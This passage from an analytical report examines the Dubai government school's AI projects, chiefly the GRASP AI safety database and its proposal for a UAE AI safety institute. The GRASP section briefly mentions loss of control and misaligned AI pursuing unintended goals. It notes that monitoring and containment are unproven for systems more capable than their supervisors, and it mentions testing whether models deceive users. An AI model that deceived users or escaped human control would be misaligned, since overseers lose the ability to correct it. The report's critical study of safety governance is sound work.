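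Roeske's phrase is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, in which the authors call themselves independent researchers. However, the text does not read like a brief for Google, since it warns that a few large technology companies control most AI platforms, data and patents, and suggests that they can influence the rules small firms must obey. If the funding had an effect, it was more likely on the choice of subject. The survey asked companies what regulation cost them, while a survey of workers or consumers might have asked about harm from a lack of regulation.

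Salem told Al Bayan that the school's research with Google, Microsoft and Meta deals with AI adoption, digital transformation and the safety of society in the digital age. He said it has covered ten Arab countries so far. Al Bayan did not report which company supports which subject.

### The AI Atlas

Company surveys provide little information about how governments use AI. The AI Atlas, which the school announced as a prototype in November 2026, is meant to cover both public bodies and companies. The school is working on it with researchers from Stanford University and several public and private organisations in Dubai. Officials would be able to use an interactive dashboard to look up AI projects by organisation, sector and stage of implementation. The team also plans to assess the projects' ethics and their actual and potential effects.

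This design could avoid some weaknesses of the survey. A firm that says it "uses AI" might have a finished product or one employee trying out a chatbot, whereas an Atlas entry would describe a particular use and how far it has progressed. Separating achieved effects from potential ones would be even more valuable, since announcements about government technology often mix the two.

The Atlas's reliability will depend largely on who supplies its entries and who checks them. If organisations describe their own projects, the Atlas will rely on self-reporting, as the survey does, and officials have little reason to list projects they abandoned. In 2025 Dubai's digital authority and the Dubai Future Foundation, which also supports the Atlas, published a review of more than 100 "high-impact" uses of AI in the city's government, according to Zawya's *Digital Dubai and Dubai Future Foundation launch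 inaugural Dubai State of AI*. Since that review already covers Dubai's successes, the Atlas would add most by including failures and uses outside Dubai.

### Training officials

Middle East AI News' *MBRSG launches world’s first master’s in AI governance for government* mentions a national mandate in the UAE to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Officials will have to buy, supervise and answer for these systems, which helps explain the demand for training.

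The programme's most specialised training is in AI ethics. In June 2023 the school signed an agreement with the IEEE's standards association on joint research and courses for "AI Ethics Assessors" (MBRSG, 2023). The school and the UAE government's AI office developed a five-day course, held in May 2025, that used the IEEE's CertifAIEd curriculum and let participants earn the IEEE's assessor qualification, according to HiDubai Focus' *MBRSG Launches AI Ethics Assessment Programme to Advance Responsible Tech Use*. About three-quarters of firms in the company survey said that a lack of ethics expertise limited them, and the course addresses that shortage. But Salem described the graduates as people authorised to assess AI in their own workplaces, so the training strengthens internal checks rather than outside evaluation, which the survey found was weaker.

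In February 2025 the school also signed a memorandum with the UN Development Programme (UNDP, 2025). They promised a joint platform for research and accredited training in digital and AI skills for policymakers, and work on ways to evaluate AI ethics. The number of people trained would be a better measure of the partnership than these commitments.

The largest plan is an online course in Arabic, "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation in Government". The school announced it at the World Governments Summit in 2026, with the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School and UNESCO as partners. Experts from Oxford teach it by video, using UNESCO's list of the skills officials need and case studies from Arab governments, according to Zawya's *MBRSG launches executive programme on AI and digital transformation for Arab governments* (2026). Topics include data governance, law, cybersecurity,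 ethics and the design of public services. A free course in Arabic could reach officials in poorer countries whose governments would not pay for executive training in Dubai.

In November 2026 the school announced a free, open programme with the same partners, apparently the same course, and set a target of 25 million Arab public employees. Neither Al Bayan's article on the announcement nor the earlier press release gives enrolment or completion figures. The target is more than 800 times the total number of participants the school has counted in its executive courses since it opened, which is about 30,000. Video lessons can reach far more people than classrooms, but 25 million looks more like an estimate of everyone who might benefit than a forecast of how many will take the course.

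## AI safety: the GRASP database and the proposal for a UAE safety institute

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, failure and loss of human control. The school's main project in this field is Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP), an online database that it launched in Paris on 9 February 2025. GRASP maps risks and ways to reduce them, while the later AI Atlas maps uses of AI. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025), the report that describes the database, begins with the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, citing a survey of researchers and estimates by the heads of AI companies.

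### From Project SAFE to GRASP

GRASP began at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. The G7 countries had asked GPAI for practical work on generative AI, and GPAI's 2024 plan included the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI project (SAFE). Half of SAFE dealt with testing AI models, and the other half mapped methods for making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people) safe. The school expanded this map into GRASP, partly to involve more non-Western institutions, according to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*.

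GPAI planned the mapping report before it merged with the OECD in mid-2024. The members of the two bodies therefore did not approve the text, and it does not represent their positions.

The school hosted and managed GRASP and provided staff and some of the money, but the expertise in AI safety came largely from its partners. CeSIA, a Paris organisation that teaches AI safety and works on AI governance, supervised the technical work and did most of it. Its researchers devised the classification of risks and solutions and built tools to automate the literature review. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) helped with the review. The other funders were the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and GPAI's support centre in Tokyo, which also gave strategic guidance.

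Cyrus Hodes, a non-resident fellow at the school, led the project and co-led SAFE. He had earlier advised the UAE's minister for AI, according to the school's profile of him. The March 2025 report lists Salem in a supporting role, alongside Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie of CeSIA, but St Antony's College now describes Salem as GRASP's co-director. The school's profile still names Hodes as leader, so the two probably lead GRASP together.

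Hodes also founded AI Safety Connect, whose Paris event hosted the launch, according to Just Security's *Cyrus Hodes*. He is a partner in a venture fund that invests in "responsible AI", and GRASP is partly meant to show investors market opportunities in AI safety. The school discloses the fund in his profile, and there is no sign that the fund has influenced GRASP's entries. Still, the person who oversees a list of safety products would ideally not invest in companies that might sell them.

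### How the database works

GRASP consists of short articles that link to each other. An article on a risk contains a definition, the main causes, related risks and links to possible solutions. Its tags show the type of harm, the stage at which it arises and the kind of AI involved. An article on a solution explains how the method works, which tools or policies put it into practice, and what its limitations are. Methods still in development have a separate type of article.

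An official buying software that ranks job applicants would start with "discrimination and toxicity", one of GRASP's broad areas of risk, and move down to a narrower risk such as biased decisions. The article on that risk might list causes such as training data that reflects past discrimination in hiring. Its links would lead her to audits and runtime monitoring, the two methods that the OECD post gives for this area. In an audit, examiners might compare how often the software rejects equally qualified men and women. Runtime monitoring checks the software's decisions while it is in use, so it can detect bias that appears only with real applicants. The GRASP team also set out to link risks to laws and standards, including the European Union's AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk. The official could then ask the seller for an audit and a monitoring plan, but she would still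 need to find out which audits are good.

The OECD post lists eight areas of risk, which largely follow the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from earlier classifications. GRASP has no separate area for human-computer interaction, as MIT does, but adds areas for loss of control and the race to build advanced AI, which shifts the emphasis towards the most extreme risks. News coverage of the launch instead mentioned three categories: malicious use, poor design or misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), and unintended harm to society. Hodes and Corruble use almost the same three categories, so these seem to be a coarser grouping of the same material.

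The totals are hard to reconcile. At the launch, ITEdgeNews reported that the project had analysed more than 80 types of risk and classified over 200 solutions. A month later, Hodes and Corruble counted about 80 articles, covering both risks and solutions. Most of the 200 solutions therefore cannot have had separate articles. The figure of 200 may include every tool or technique that an article mentions.

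### What a listing is worth

Hodes and Corruble promise that GRASP will include assessments of how effective its listed methods are wherever there is evidence. But they also write that the mapping "primarily catalogs available solutions" and advise organisations to consult experts before adopting any of them. The second description is probably more accurate, because they plan to add measures of effectiveness in later versions. The OECD post nevertheless contains a guarantee that users will have access to the most "effective safety solutions".

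The team wants officials to find neglected risks by looking for those with few or no solutions, but the number of solutions listed for a risk is a poor guide to how well they protect people. Loss of control, for example, would look well covered because GRASP lists monitoring and containment for it, but nobody has shown that either would work on a system more capable than the people supervising it.

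The choice of methods also draws on a fairly small circle of researchers. Besides the MIT repository, GRASP builds on Grey, Segerie and colleagues' *AI Safety Atlas* (2024), CeSIA's own textbook. Vincent Corruble, who co-wrote the mapping report, also advised on the textbook. Experts from GPAI, the research organisation RAND and the Canadian institute Mila reviewed the mapping, and their review probably caught some omissions.

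The school calls GRASP the "first comprehensive global database of AI safety solutions" on its project page, MBRSG's *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness*. Four months before GRASP launched, however, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) had provided an extensive catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. GRASP may have been the first searchable website to link risks to ways of managing them, which is a narrower claim. That advantage has since shrunk because the MIT team now publishes a classification of mitigations that users can match to specific risks, with examples such as third-party audits in MIT AI Risk Repository's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*

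The team intended to update GRASP continuously, but Hodes and Corruble wrote that the schedule would depend on funding. The project still seems to be active, since Salem told Al Bayan in November 2026 that the Centre's work included a project to monitor AI safety worldwide, presumably GRASP. The newspaper did not say how many entries had been added, and a database of AI safety methods unchanged since early 2025 would be badly out of date by now.

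Another aim was to integrate GRASP into the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. This does not appear to have happened, although the catalogue was still taking new tools in June 2026. The school's project page still describes the mapping as "to be published" on the OECD's AI website. Hodes and Corruble's report is on that website, but it has the placeholder "insert website URL" instead of the database's address. A listing in the catalogue would have brought GRASP more users, but it would not have proved the database's quality, because the OECD does not vet or endorse the entries.

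### The case for a UAE safety institute

The other half of Project SAFE produced GPAI's *Assuring AI in 2025* (2025), a review of the work of the world's AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK created the first one after it hosted a summit on AI safety in 2023. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) explains that governments need an independent source of evidence because companies' tests of their own models are not enough for proper oversight.

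In July 2025 the school proposed an AI safety institute for the UAE in a policy brief, *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (MBRSG, 2025). Two months earlier, the UAE and the United States had announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, including 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). In its summary of the brief, the school put the agreed investment in AI infrastructure at $150 billion. In return for advanced American chips, the UAE accepted binding commitments to stop the technology from reaching others. The school argued that the country had become a centre of AI infrastructure without becoming a leader in AI security, and that an institute would close this gap.

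The proposed institute would research advanced AI security, develop ways to verify that systems and their users meet agreed requirements, and coordinate with other countries. The school expected it to help the UAE meet its obligations to the United States, protect its investments and shape international safety standards. *Bridging the AI Divide* similarly argues that Arab states should set standards as well as follow them.

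Some of the supporting claims are weak. The school writes that Abu Dhabi could serve nearly half the world's population within 2,000 miles. A circle of that size covers most of India, Pakistan and the Middle East, and holds closer to a third of humanity. The school also counts the state's investments through G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and MGX, an investment firm, as an advantage for the institute. The two firms could help pay for it, but G42 also develops AI, so the institute would need to be independent of one of its most important potential backers.

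The school's best argument is that the UAE has good relations with competing AI powers. GRASP is some evidence for this, since the school brought together researchers from Paris and Beijing with money from a US-based non-profit. The limits of these relations are clearer in business. Under American pressure, G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment from its data centres (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026, *The new playbook for AI leadership*). An institute that helped to enforce security promises to Washington might find it hard to share test results with Beijing.

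The brief is also more about security than its title suggests. Preventing the theft or diversion of chips is a different task from testing whether a model could help a terrorist or deceive its users. The UAE has started on the security task without an institute. G42 is piloting a system that lets American partners see in real time how companies in the UAE use American chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In July 2026 the United States lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced chips to the UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Because the UAE did not need a safety institute to get the chips, the brief loses much of its most practical argument, though the case for testing models is as strong as before.

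In the brief, the school responds to the common worry that safety work slows growth by arguing that an institute would protect investments and complement the UAE's role as an infrastructure hub. Hodes and Corruble argue more generally that safety measures build public trust and prevent accidents that might lead to restrictive regulation. Both arguments are reasonable over the long run, and protecting chips clearly helps a country that wants to buy more of them. But if an institute found that a profitable model was dangerous, someone would have to delay or restrict it, which would slow growth for a while. Most existing institutes leave that decision to others, because they advise governments and have no power to stop a release.

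### What the UAE has set up

The UAE does not appear to have created an AI safety institute. In November 2025, Opinio Juris listed eight countries that had one: the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India.

The closest equivalent to a safety institute is the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which opened in Abu Dhabi in May 2026 under the government's Cyber Security Council. It tests and certifies AI models, agents and applications for government bodies, critical infrastructure operators and companies (Middle East AI News, *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*). The tests take place before deployment (Digital Watch, *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*). Safety institutes do such testing too, but they also study the dangers of the most advanced models wherever companies develop them,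 whereas the lab mainly certifies products for organisations in the UAE.

The lab's independence is also open to question, because Cisco, an American supplier of AI infrastructure, is helping to run this national testing service. The council set up the lab with Cisco and the software firm Open Innovation AI, and Cisco is also a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus. The school is not among the lab's named partners, so there is no reason to credit its brief with the idea.

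In June 2026 the government also created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. It combines the responsibilities of three existing bodies and reports to the cabinet, according to GovCon Exec's *UAE Establishes Federal AI & Data Authority*. Its head is Omar Al Olama, the minister who has led the country's adoption of AI. He is thus responsible for both promoting and overseeing AI, and an independent institute could have provided a check.

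Companies have their own schemes. *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* (Cabral, 2025) reports that G42 published a safety framework three days before GRASP was launched. On the day of the launch, G42 and Microsoft opened a Responsible AI Foundation to promote good practice in the Middle East and the Global South, according to *UAE's G42, Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* (Arab News, 2025). Such schemes can improve how the companies work, but they do not provide the independent testing that governments created safety institutes to carry out.

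### Outside views of UAE policy

Ray and colleagues gave the UAE 17.5 points out of 25 for its readiness for AI, enough to call it an "advanced AI power". They praised the speed of its institutions and its long-term planning but gave its governance a middling score. The country's ethical guidelines have no enforcement mechanisms, and Dubai's rules on AI in healthcare and self-driving vehicles do not apply in its free zones, areas with special business rules where many foreign companies operate. More than 50 chief AI officers work in government bodies, but their authority varies. Ray and colleagues also cite the 2026 AI and Democracy Index, which places the UAE in "Tier 4" because it has no laws on algorithmic transparency and weak independent oversight.

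Google paid for this assessment, and the UAE Embassy funds other work by the same centre at the Atlantic Council. The funding makes the criticisms more credible, since neither sponsor had much reason to want them, but it is also a reason to treat the praise with more caution.

Islam Al Khatib is much harsher in *Beyond Techwashing*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. It argues that the UAE's AI policy serves state security and geopolitical influence as well as the economy. The main evidence is G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Al Khatib connects the company to ToTok, a messaging app that the state allegedly used for mass surveillance, and points out that UAE law forbids people from sending government information to any organisation without a licence. The essay wrongly names Sheikh Mohammed, rather than Al Olama, as the first AI minister,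 and at one point confuses ToTok with TikTok. These errors do not affect the argument about G42's links to the state.

The UAE Government presents its policy differently in *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), which commits it to six principles: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. The government supports international rules that would hold countries accountable for AI tools intended to harm or destabilise others, and it wants checkpoints in AI tools so that governments can verify that the tools meet ethical standards. The section on safety is mainly about security, and the only national body it names is the Cyber Security Council, which now governs the testing lab. A separate government policy, *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, sets minimum security requirements for AI systems in the country.

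These measures would protect the state's systems from attackers but give residents little protection from the state's own use of AI. GRASP covers this danger, and Hodes and Corruble list "mass surveillance and oppression" among the malicious uses of AI, next to cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The school's summary of its brief includes no comparable danger and concentrates on protecting infrastructure, investments and American technology. To deal with surveillance, a UAE institute would need access to the systems of the police and security services, permission to publish what it found, and freedom to investigate a company chaired by the national security adviser.
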